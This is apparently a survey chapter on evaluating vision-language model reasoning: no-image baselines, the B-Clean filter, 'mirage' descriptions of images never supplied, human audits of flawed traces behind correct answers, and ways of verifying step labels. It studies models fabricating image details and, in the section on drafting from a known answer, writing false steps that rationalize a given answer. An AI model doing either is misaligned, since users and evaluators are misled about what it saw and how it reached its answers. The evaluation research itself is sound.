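To find questions that can be answered from the text alone, many benchmark builders tell a model that the image has been removed and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro both ways. When they told the model that the image had been removed, they also asked it to give reasons for its guess.

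With the instruction, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. The model did better without it in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways, deducing what it can from the question when it treats its answer as a guess, and also drawing on hidden patterns in the dataset when it proceeds as if an image were there.

That is one possible explanation, but an instruction to guess might also lead a model to reason less carefully, and the experiment covered only one model. Either way, a filter that asks models to guess can miss questions they could answer without the image.

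### Removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks usable again. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then remove every question that any model got right and compare the models on the rest, this time with images.

B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks when the candidate models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

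Lucky guesses would have caused much of that loss even if the text contained no clues. Three models guessing independently among four options would give at least one correct answer on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). B-Clean doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a real leak, so the 75% doesn't estimate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. *ASTERISM* (2026) used a much stricter audit on 19 benchmarks with several images per question, and found that the question alone was enough to answer only 3.0% of 32,688 items, although one image was enough for another 21.2%. The question alone was enough for 16.1% of the multi-image problems in MV-MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

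The order of the models changed on two of the three cleaned benchmarks, although Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76.0% to 68.0% before cleaning and trailed it by 67.1% to 68.2% after. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 65.9% to 65.5% before cleaning and trailed by 39.1% to 41.1% after. The new gaps are about five and ten questions, too few to establish which model is better. The more reliable result is that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro.

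On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score dropped from 61.5% to 15.4% after B-Clean filtering, below the 20% expected from random guessing. B-Clean keeps only questions that a model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeated its no-image answers would score zero. The below-chance score suggests that GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer with and without the image, though some of the remaining questions may be very hard or have a faulty key. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) also judged MicroVQA the least dependent on its images of the four benchmarks they examined.

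A B-Clean score is meaningful only within the comparison that produced it, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge, because each candidate's mistakes determine which questions remain. One way to avoid this problem is to evaluate a model that took no part in the filtering. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) did this for questions about traffic videos, with B-Clean as one of several filters.

### What a model does with an image it has

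A high no-image accuracy shows that the items can be answered without the image, but not that a model ignores the image when it has one. Someone who knows the stages of a bacteriophage infection could answer a question about them from memory and still look at the figure. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and their results rule it out, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 36 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them.

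A question may still not be answerable from the text even if models do no better on it with the image. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions selected because they seemed to need their images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' combined accuracy was the same with and without the image. The researchers then shuffled the no-image results across questions, which removes any real link between the two runs, and still found ties on 17.0%, only 3.2 percentage points fewer. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without it on only 26.

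No-image accuracy also depends on how often a model declines to answer. In the same audit, GPT-5 nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of the questions when the images were removed, compared with 1.1% for the small model Ristretto-3B. A model that often declines to answer can therefore appear more dependent on images than it is.

Pairs of images test more directly whether a model uses the image. Ye and colleagues ask for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. That point is at (−1, −1) in one image and at (6, −1) in an otherwise identical one. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and fails the pair. On a related test with 600 pairs, in which the question names the point, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got both answers right for 45.5% of the pairs. The model could therefore use an image when the question required one, even though it kept two thirds of its above-chance accuracy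 on MathVerse without images.

Rising scores are just as hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues trained the same model twice by rewarding correct answers to geometry questions, once with the real diagrams and once with plain grey images. On tests with real diagrams, accuracy rose by 23.8 points after normal training and by 12.5 points after training on grey images. Over half of the improvement therefore required no visual information during training.

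### Descriptions of images that were never there

A no-image run also produces reasoning traces, which are more relevant to step-level evaluation than the scores are. Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to newspapers, and sent them to models without any image. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage, a confident description of an image the model had never received.

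All the frontier models produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages in 90% to 100% of cases. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat interfaces until the researchers added a line stating that the message had one attachment.

The models describe the missing images in specific detail. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with fitting anatomical details. When asked to name a chemical structure, Gemini 3 Pro described a ring with two groups attached, numbered the atoms, worked out the spatial arrangement and named the molecule. The name is correct for the molecule it described,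 so the inference steps are valid, but the model invented every perception step.

The Phantom-0 rates may be somewhat too high. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of judge, which sees only the response, on questions with blank or wrong images. When people checked a sample, they agreed with fewer than half of its mirage verdicts. Some of the judge's errors came from responses that correctly described the wrong image, which cannot happen in Phantom-0. Mirages are still common across models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah and colleagues, 2026) measured rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on about 19,000 samples.

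Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to training data in which every question comes with the right image, so a model never learns to say that the image is missing. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on such data, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding examples in which the correct response was to decline lowered the rate to 6.1%, but the model then declined to answer 22.2% of questions with valid images.

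Mirages also occur when the model receives the wrong image. When Ahmed and colleagues showed the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B a different image of the same general kind, such as another patient's scan, it answered as if the image fitted the question 37.5% of the time, according to a judge that tends to overcount. Ben-Levi and colleagues point out that when the right image is present, nobody can tell from a response alone whether it is a mirage. As an indirect sign, they use whether the model gives the same answer in similar words with and without the image. Classifiers that compared the internal activations behind matched pairs of responses predicted labels based on this sign with 71.0% to 97.4% accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark. The labels are only a proxy, because a model that reads the image can still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

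In *Mirage*, models that answered benchmark questions without images described images that would support their answers, and rarely mentioned the shortcuts they might have used. A trace for the rainfall chart could likewise state that the May bar reaches 80 and the April bar 50 even if the model never received the chart. Comparing the trace with the chart can establish that these values are correct, but neither that comparison nor the trace's fluency shows that the model read them from the bars.

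## Human audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

Several research teams have checked the written reasoning behind answers that a benchmark would mark correct, to estimate how often that reasoning is flawed. Their estimates vary widely, partly because the teams counted different things as flaws.

### Two early audits

For the MathVista audit of Bard, Lu and colleagues gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers 250 of the chatbot's responses, each with its image, question and correct answer. The workers judged whether each answer was right and whether its explanation was right, partly right or wrong. For wrong explanations, they also chose a cause, such as a miscalculation or an invented fact.

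Bard gave the correct answer with a partly wrong explanation in 6.8% of its responses, and with a completely wrong one in 8.1%. In another 44.6%, both the answer and the explanation were wrong, so at most 55.4% of the answers were correct. At least 27% of the correct answers (14.9/55.4) had a flawed explanation. If Bard's accuracy on this sample matched its 34.8% on MathVista's *testmini* subset, the figure would be about 43%.

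In one geometry problem, Bard gave the correct answer, 12, but misidentified the symbols and relationships in the figure. It applied the law of cosines, while the expected solution used the properties of an isosceles triangle.

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V on 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The prompt asked for three sections: a description of the image, relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning that ended in an answer. Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, divided the questions so that each had one grader. They graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and could see the journal's answer and explanation as they did so.

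GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. However, 60 of its 169 correct answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. Some answers had more than one flawed section, bringing the total to 82.

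In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it chose the right diagnosis without giving a sound reason for ruling out a similar condition.

Many of the 60 flawed answers probably had only minor flaws. The grading guidelines define "incorrect" reasoning as severely flawed reasoning that leads to an incorrect conclusion. If the physicians followed this definition, they had to grade flawed reasoning behind a correct answer as partially correct. An image description also counted as partially correct if it missed minor details or contained small inaccuracies that did not affect the overall interpretation.

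### Checking each sentence against the image

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, assessed traces sentence by sentence. Their judge, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image. It then labels each sentence as perception or reasoning, and each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful. A sentence is visually faithful in this sense if it matches the image, whether or not it influenced the model's answer. The prompt tells the judge not to evaluate the final answer. The main measure is

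unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences.

To compare the judge with people, two of the researchers annotated 300 traces from ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model. The questions came from MMEvalPro, with 100 each from its MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista parts. Agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation in which 1 means identical ratings, was 0.93 for the number of perception steps and 0.69 for the number of unfaithful ones. On the ScienceQA traces, the correlation for unfaithful steps was 0.56.

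These figures compare counts per trace, so they do not show whether the judge and the annotators flagged the same sentences. In the sample annotation task, a trace lists five solute particles in one solution and four in another. The annotator records two perception steps and one unfaithful step, but not which particle count is wrong. A judge that flagged the other particle count would still match the annotator's totals perfectly.

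Traces had an average of 3.2 to 3.4 perception steps, and the annotators judged an average of 0.6 of them, almost a fifth, to be unfaithful. One trace had eight unfaithful steps, so the number of traces with at least one cannot be worked out from the average.

Using the automatic judge, Uppaal and colleagues found that a model that answers more accurately does not necessarily describe images more accurately. They tested four models, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model, on the visual perception benchmark MMVP. OpenVLThinker had the highest accuracy (50.7%) but also the highest unfaithful perception rate (11.8%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest accuracy (30.7%) and the lowest unfaithful perception rate (6.9%). Four closely related models are too few to establish a trend.

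Uppaal and colleagues also tried repairing the traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for the first unfaithful sentence, and the original model rewrote it and continued from there. On MMVP, this lowered the unfaithful perception rate of all four models and raised the accuracy of three. OpenVLThinker's rate fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%, or about nine fewer correct answers on the 300-question test.

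### Audits published in 2026

The most detailed human ratings of recent models come from radiology. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists rated four models' responses to 94 questions from the 2025 exam without knowing which model had written each one. They gave each response two scores from 1 to 5, one for the image findings alone and one for the whole response, including the reasoning and the answer.

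The researchers looked more closely at responses with poor findings, meaning an average findings score of 2.5 or lower. They do not report how many of these responses had correct answers, but their totals give a range. GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers and had 34 responses with poor findings, so at least 15 of its 75 correct answers had poor findings. The number could be as high as 34 if all the responses with poor findings had correct answers.

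| Model | Correct answers (of 94) | Responses with poor findings | Share of correct answers with poor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | 2% to 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | 11% to 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | 20% to 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 35 | 16% to 50% |

The true shares are probably closer to the lower limits, because a model that misreads a scan is more likely to get the answer wrong. GPT-5.1 answered 75 of the 94 questions correctly with the images and 73 without them, so its poor descriptions may have lowered its score only slightly.

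One question showed a pregnant woman's ovarian cyst with a nodule that looked like cancer. Two of five newly certified radiologists got this question wrong, but all four models correctly diagnosed a benign endometriotic cyst. Only Gemini 3 Pro assessed the nodule in detail and explained why cancer was unlikely. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not mention the nodule, and GPT-5.1 also placed the cyst on the wrong side of the body.

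Automatic checks make larger audits possible. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asked seven models about physical scenes, such as a block on a slope. Each model had to write a trace with separate fields for the initial situation, the change, the resulting situation and the answer, which a mostly rule-based program then checked. Among correct answers, the share with a physically invalid trace was 18% for Claude Opus 4.7, 24% for GPT-5.5, 31% for GPT-4o and 42% for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This share was lower for more accurate models.

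Some of the rules are crude. One looks for expected keywords in the physical law that the model names, so it could reject a correct law stated in unusual words. Bourigault reports comparing the program with two human annotators on 400 traces. The annotators confirmed 84% of the errors that the program flagged, and the program found 78% of the errors that the annotators identified. However, one table lists the 400 traces as a "target", so the annotators may not have completed them all.

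*See2Think* (2026) had two annotators review an automatic judge's assessments of 240 visual reasoning traces by GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL. They considered 70% to 80% of the judge's scores reasonable, and over 90% at least partially reasonable. Reviewing a score is easier than grading a trace from scratch, but seeing the score may influence the reviewer.

### Three kinds of flaw

A flawed trace can still be good evidence that a model solved the problem, depending on the flaw. For the three-bar chart (34, 27 and 22, with a correct difference of 12), a trace can have three kinds of flaw.

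- A **harmless slip** does not affect the solution. The model reads the middle bar as 30 but never uses that value.
- In the case of an **error later corrected**, the model first reads the highest bar as 36, checks the gridlines, changes the value to 34 and continues with that.
- With an **error on which the answer depends**, the false statement is part of the derivation. An example is the pair of readings 36 and 24, whose errors cancel.

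An auditor can check whether a correct answer depends on a false statement by correcting only that statement and reworking the steps that follow. Changing the middle bar from 30 to 27 leaves the answer at 12. Changing 36 to 34 while keeping 24 gives 10, so the original answer depended on the error. Correcting both 36 and 24 would give 12 again and hide the dependence. The procedure tests whether the answer follows from the written steps, but the model may have reached it in some other way.

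Traces can also contradict themselves and still end in the right answer, as in an example from the benchmark CRYSTAL.

None of the audits of vision-language models described above separates all three kinds. The MathVista audit distinguishes partly wrong explanations from completely wrong ones. Jin and colleagues' guidelines distinguish minor inaccuracies from serious ones, but their 35.5% figure does not separate the two. Miki and colleagues classified poor findings by type, such as missed or invented lesions, but did not record whether the answer depended on them. Bourigault's program checks whether the answer is compatible with the trace, so it detects contradictions but not errors that cancel out.

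Uppaal and colleagues count any sentence that misrepresents the image when measuring the unfaithful perception rate, but their prompt for repairing traces is meant to exclude visual errors that are minor or irrelevant to the question. Step-by-step human labels, such as those in VisualProcessBench, can show where an error is, but someone still has to work out whether the answer depends on it.

No audit here counts corrected errors separately, so it is unclear how many of the reported flaws were corrected. Corrected errors may be uncommon in some tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which tested models on objects built from coloured blocks, found that visual misreadings often persisted through the reasoning.

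Work on text-only models shows how much the severity of a flaw matters. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models reviewed solutions by nemotron-3-super to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Solutions with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, but only 0.17 that the panel considered fatal, so at most 17% of these solutions can have had a fatal defect. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal.

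*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports a much higher rate, with flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers by three small text models. Other models scored each reasoning step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

The 0.8 threshold largely determines the result. Advani tested values from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as a compromise between missed flaws and false alarms. A trace with one wrong step out of four averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while one with a wrong step out of five averages exactly 0.8 and passes. With a threshold of 0.7, the four-step trace would pass too. A single partial flaw is enough to fail a two-step trace, but a ten-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.9 and passes even if the answer depends on that step. The figure therefore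 measures how densely errors occur in a trace, and it is not comparable with the physicians' 35.5%.

### How reliable the graders are

Expert graders often disagree about reasoning. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. When additional physicians graded 34 of GPT-4V's responses, Jin and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47 for image descriptions, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning. Agreement was lowest on the image descriptions, where the physicians had found the most flaws. The two radiologists in the Japanese study reached 0.65 for image findings, using a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

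The instructions given to graders can matter more than who the graders are. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, compared how a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and native speakers of eleven languages graded solutions to text-only mathematics problems. The judge and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct (kappa 0.93), but hardly at all on whether a failed solution had identified an important detail and then dropped or misused it (0.09).

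A second group of native speakers agreed fairly well with the first on this question (0.66), so people could apply the category consistently. When the judge received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Beesetty also found that faulty translations caused some of the judge's verdicts. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems lacked a necessary clause, so a model could solve the problem as written and still appear to have reasoned badly.

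Graders who know the correct answer may be more lenient towards a trace that reaches it, or stricter towards one that takes a different route from the official explanation. They also still need expertise. In Jin and colleagues' study, all the physicians had the official explanations, but they found more hidden flaws in specialties where they had answered more questions correctly themselves (a rank correlation of 0.92 across nine specialties). If the less accurate physicians overlooked flaws, the study's figure of 35.5% is too low.

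Short explanations can make a model's reasoning look worse or better than it is. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4V to be concise, yet their guidelines marked down reasoning that skipped steps. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.1 received some of its low findings scores because it did not describe the images, which a different prompt might have fixed. Such an omission does not show that the model misread anything. But a short trace also contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so a terse model can appear more reliable than one that explains itself fully.

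The samples are also small. With 169 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval around Jin and colleagues' 35.5% runs from about 28% to 43%, before allowing for disagreement between graders. They did not grade the physicians' own reasoning, so there is no human rate for comparison. Bard and GPT-4V date from 2023, and none of the audits includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Bourigault found lower rates for stronger models, which suggests that the early figures would be too high for current models, but the lowest rate in that study was still 18%.

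## How step-by-step solutions are produced and verified

The audits above graded traces that models had already written. To score steps routinely or train models on them, researchers need a stock of verified traces, meaning traces whose individual steps have been checked by people or automatically. The reliability of that verification depends on who or what did the checking. In one dataset, three people worked out each solution and resolved their disagreements. Another dataset accepted a step if a model could still reach the right answer from it, and nobody read the steps.

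### People write every step

The most laborious method is to have people write the solutions from scratch. *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this for 600 visual puzzles, most of them from China's civil service examination. Each puzzle has a short question and an image with the answer options, and solving it means finding a pattern in shapes, symmetries or numbers of lines.

Bi and colleagues first tried the common practice of having a model draft a solution and people or another model review it. The drafts were too poor to use as a starting point. The best model they tested solved only 21.7% of the puzzles, less than the 25% expected from guessing. So three annotators worked on each solution independently and resolved differences by discussion. The result for model drafts is from 2025 and concerns models such as OpenAI's o1, so it may not hold for newer ones.

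The result is a reference trace, a solution supplied with an item, against which a model's steps are compared. People have agreed that the trace leads from the image to the answer, which is stronger support than any other method here provides, but it shows only one route. The annotators recorded the visual features that mattered and usually left out the initial perception, which tends to happen without people noticing. Bi and colleagues also chose puzzles that require trial and error, but a trace that goes straight to the answer omits the failed attempts. A model that tests for symmetry, rejects it and then counts lines may therefore write true steps that the reference lacks.

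Comparing a model's steps with a human solution still requires a good checker. In a trial on 40 puzzles, three open language models rated how well o1's reasoning matched the human solution, on a scale up to 10. o1 answered only six puzzles correctly, but its reasoning averaged between 6.35 and 8.35, depending on the judge and the version of the reference. Bi and colleagues concluded that the judges overrate reasoning that looks similar on the surface. A control gives better evidence for this than the wrong answers do, since mostly correct reasoning can end in a wrong choice. When the judges compared the human solution with expanded versions of itself, those versions scored only 0.55 to 1.5 points higher than o1's reasoning.

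Checking a model's steps takes people less time than writing solutions. For VisualProcessBench, 13 annotators labelled 26,950 steps in 2,866 model-written solutions in three days. At about $37 per person per day, the work cost roughly $1,440, or about five cents a step. If they worked eight-hour days, they averaged about 42 seconds per step. They could see the correct answers and could skip questions they did not understand. The researchers reviewed about a tenth of each batch and sent back batches with errors.

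### Drafting from a known answer

Having a model write the traces is cheaper. If the model isn't given the answer, a program can run a first test by comparing each trace's final answer with the answer key and discarding the traces that don't match. Some researchers instead give the model the answer at the start, as Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) did in *SVSR* when they built training data for a model that checks its own work.

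A model that already has the answer may rationalize it by writing steps that lead to it, whether or not those steps are true. On the three-bar chart, a model that misreads the highest bar as 36 but correctly reads the lowest as 22 gets 14 instead of 12 and fails the answer test. If it already has the answer 12, it can report the lowest bar as 24, and the trace will pass.

If 60% of a model's traces are sound and a fifth of the others still end in the right answer, discarding traces with wrong answers raises the share of sound traces to 88%. If the model is given the answer as a hint and always ends with it, the same test discards nothing, and the share stays at 60% unless the hint improves the reasoning. It might well do so, since a solver who knows the answer can sometimes work backwards to a valid method. But only a check of the steps can show whether the reasoning improved, because every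 trace ends in the right answer either way.

### Labelling a step by where it leads

Monte Carlo labelling avoids reading the steps. A model takes a partial solution and completes it many times, with some randomness, and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, used this method to build VisualPRM400K, a set of about 400,000 solutions with 2 million steps. They sampled four solutions per question from the InternVL2.5 family of models and merged steps where a solution had more than 12. For each step, they generated 16 continuations and computed

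expected accuracy = continuations with the correct answer / 16.

A step counts as correct if at least one of its 16 continuations reaches the correct answer. About 10% of the steps failed this test. Labeling the steps took roughly 32 million continuations but no human judgment beyond the existing answer keys.

VisualPRM is a process reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained to label each step of a solution right or wrong.

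A "correct" label means only that the model can still reach the expected answer from this point. A false step can pass if a continuation corrects it, makes a second error that cancels it, or guesses the answer. If 10% of continuations from a false step succeed, all 16 fail with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, so the step is labeled "correct" with probability 0.81. The table shows this probability for different success rates, and under a stricter rule that requires at least three successes.

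| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Labelled correct if one success is enough | Labelled correct if three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 4% |
| 10% | 81% | 21% |
| 25% | 99% | 80% |

The last row corresponds to random guessing among four options. On such questions, nearly any step would pass under the lenient rule if the model then guessed at random.

A stricter rule would also reject more correct steps, because a low success count can result from a hard question as well as a wrong step. On a hard question, the model may succeed only 10% of the time even when every step so far is correct. By the same table, requiring three successes would then label 79% of those correct steps as wrong.

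No threshold on expected accuracy can reliably detect errors that cancel out. Suppose a solution misreads two bars by the same amount, stating "The highest bar reaches 36" and "The lowest bar reaches 24". Almost every continuation will subtract and get 12, which is the correct difference, so the expected accuracy is close to 1, as high as for a correct reading.

One example from the dataset shows how noisy the labels can be. The question asks for the date in a scanned letter, which contains "11/20". One step is only an empty heading, "Steps broken down:", but it counts as correct because it had two successes in 16. The step before it had three, and the statement that the letter mentions 11/20 had nine. The final step, "Final answer: 11/20", matches the letter but had no successes, presumably because the answer key gives the date in another form, so it counts as wrong.

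Wang and colleagues kept the lenient rule because stricter ones made VisualPRM a worse judge. In one test, InternVL2.5-8B wrote eight solutions to each question and VisualPRM selected the one with the best average step score. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.25 lowered the average result on seven benchmarks from 41.1% to 40.0%. In a second test, VisualPRM labelled the steps in VisualProcessBench, and the same change lowered its macro F1, which gives correct and incorrect steps equal weight, from 62.0 to 60.2. These small differences show which labels were more useful for training this model, but not whether the individual labels were right.

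The step labels added information beyond the answer key. Wang and colleagues trained a second judge on nearly the same data, but with one label for each whole solution. When choosing among eight solutions, the step-trained judge reached 41.2% and the other judge 39.7%, while a simple vote for the most common answer reached 38.8%. With 128 solutions, the step-trained judge reached 44.0%, the other judge stayed at 39.7%, and the vote reached 40.9%. Noisy step labels can therefore be useful in aggregate, even if they are too unreliable to verify the steps of a particular solution.

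In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) reused the raw scores of VisualPRM400K with much stricter rules. They labelled a step correct if at least 12 of the 16 continuations succeeded, incorrect if no more than two did, and uncertain otherwise. In the 1,378 solutions they selected for the first stage of training, 22.8% of the steps were uncertain. A step with one or two successes is labelled correct in VisualPRM but incorrect in VRPRM.

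They also asked another model, Kimi-K2.6, to judge the steps, and kept a solution only if its verdicts agreed with all the confident labels. Kimi-K2.6 could see the correct answer and had up to three attempts. Its verdicts met this standard for 82.8% of solutions with only positive labels, but for only 46.8% of those with at least one negative label. Some of the failures were formatting errors, but the gap still suggests that the two methods often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. It doesn't show which method is mistaken.

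Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise from the Monte Carlo estimates and from their choice of thresholds can carry over into training, and that no person has verified the final labels. Their judge scored 69.2 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 62.2 for VisualPRM in their rerun. But it started from a different base model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stricter filtering alone.

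### Models that check their own work

In self-verification, a model checks its own work within its reasoning trace. In SVSR, the model alternates between solving, verifying, and rectifying. After it solves part of a problem, it verifies what it has written. If it judges the work "incorrect", it rectifies the error; otherwise, it judges the work "correct" and continues solving. The phrase "Wait, let me recheck my solution" introduces each check.

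Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training examples. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model's first attempts succeeded, and gave harder questions more rounds of checking and correction. They made sure each example ended with the correct answer. Since GPT-4o had that answer and had to fill a set number of rounds, it may have written in some of the mistakes just to correct them. The examples can teach a model the form of self-correction, but they are weak evidence that GPT-4o could find errors by itself.

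They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. In the first, it imitated 5,000 of these examples. In the second, it learned from pairs of better and worse traces. It had written some of these traces itself, and a stronger vision-language model judged their quality. The table gives the results for checking and for average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Stage | Verdicts on its own steps that were right | Own errors noticed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Average accuracy |
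|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.9% | 48.2% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 57.9% |
| After imitation | 56.1% | 61.9% | 16.8% | 5.3% | 59.8% |
| After both stages | 69.2% | 69.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% | 62.5% |

The model became much better at checking itself, but it still missed about three in ten of its errors, and noticing an error often did not lead to a correct answer. The 4.6-point gain in accuracy cannot all be credited to the checks, because both stages also taught the model how to solve problems. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave the base model an average of 58.0%, about the same as without it. Measuring the effect of the checks alone would require training on the same examples without the verification steps.

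Qian and colleagues compared two ways for a model to check an answer. It can solve the problem again, or it can use proof by contradiction, which assumes the answer is right and looks for a conflict. Solving again was more accurate overall but strongly biased toward confirming the existing answer. They attribute this bias to the earlier steps, which are still in the model's context. Proof by contradiction gave more balanced verdicts, so they mixed the two methods at random.

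In one of their examples, the trained model has to find the animal in a food web that gets its energy from plants. It first writes that an arrow runs from the meadow grass to the hawk. It then writes that, "Upon closer inspection", the arrows to the hawk come from the rabbit and the vole, and it correctly chooses the rabbit. The audits did not count corrected perception steps like this one separately. The wording suggests a second look at the image, but the model could also have corrected itself from the general knowledge that hawks do not eat grass.

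### A separate model as verifier

A separate verifier checks steps that it did not write. In *MM-Verify*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained one from Qwen2-VL-7B. They first generated long solutions to mathematical questions about images, some correct and some not. GPT-4o then checked each solution step by step and judged whether the answer was correct. Sun and colleagues kept a verification only if this judgment agreed with the answer key. After training on these examples, the verifier wrote more verifications, which were filtered the same way and used for a second round of training.

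These verifications discuss individual steps, but the filter tests only whether the final verdict agrees with the answer key, so it can keep a careless verification and discard a careful one. Consider the trace that misreads the bars as 36 and 24 but still gives the correct answer, 12. A verification that overlooks both misreadings and approves the solution enters the training data, while one that spots them and rejects the solution is discarded.

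The verifier works modestly well for choosing answers. Sun and colleagues had models write several solutions to each question in MathVista's *testmini* set. The verifier judged each solution, and they compared its selections with a simple majority vote. The results below are for eight solutions per question from Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no checking | 61.1% |
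| Qwen2-VL-7B judges its own solutions | 54.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger relative, judges them | 56.2% |
| Trained verifier, first round | 61.6% |
| Trained verifier, second round | 62.5% |

This comparison isolates the effect of checking because the candidate solutions are the same throughout. The trained verifier answered about 14 more of the 1,000 questions correctly than the majority vote, a gain of 1.4 points. The untrained judges scored below the majority vote because they rejected too many good solutions in favour of bad ones. When a judge approved several solutions, a vote among those decided the answer, so a judge that approved everything would have matched the majority vote.

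### Three checks on a teacher's traces

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, check the steps as well as the answer. They wanted to train a model to reason in short, dense traces that separate observations about the image from deductions. They started with questions that had only final answers and asked GPT-5.1 to write several candidate traces for each. GPT-5.1 then verified the traces with three checks, using the correct answer as a reference.

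Each reasoning trace must pass three checks, and a trace that fails any of them is discarded. The first is whether the final answer is right. The second, visual fidelity, requires every statement about the image to rest on something explicitly visible, such as printed text, a symbol or a clearly specified attribute, rather than an estimate by eye. The third, reasoning faithfulness, requires each deduction to follow from verified observations, the question, or established facts and theorems, and it excludes circular arguments. The final set contains 8,936 examples with images and 5,788 with text only. Generating and verifying the project's training data cost about $670 in GPT-5.1 fees.

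These criteria would reject the trace with bars at 36 and 24 if the verifier reads the bars correctly. They may also reject good traces, because reading a bar's height against the gridlines when no value is printed could count as an estimate. The filter would then favour questions with well-labelled images and leave out those that depend on careful looking.

The traces served as references during training. A right answer earned 0.9 points, and a wrong one earned up to 0.8, in proportion to the share of reference steps that appeared in the model's trace (its step recall). Unsupported steps could reduce either amount by up to half. Useful steps earned a bonus. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 64.5% when training rewarded only the format and the answer, 66.1% with the partial credit and the penalty, and 67.2% with the bonus as well.

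These figures show that the reference traces were useful, but not how much the three checks contributed. One could measure their effect by training another copy on GPT-5.1 traces that had correct answers but had not gone through the visual and logical checks, then comparing the results.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

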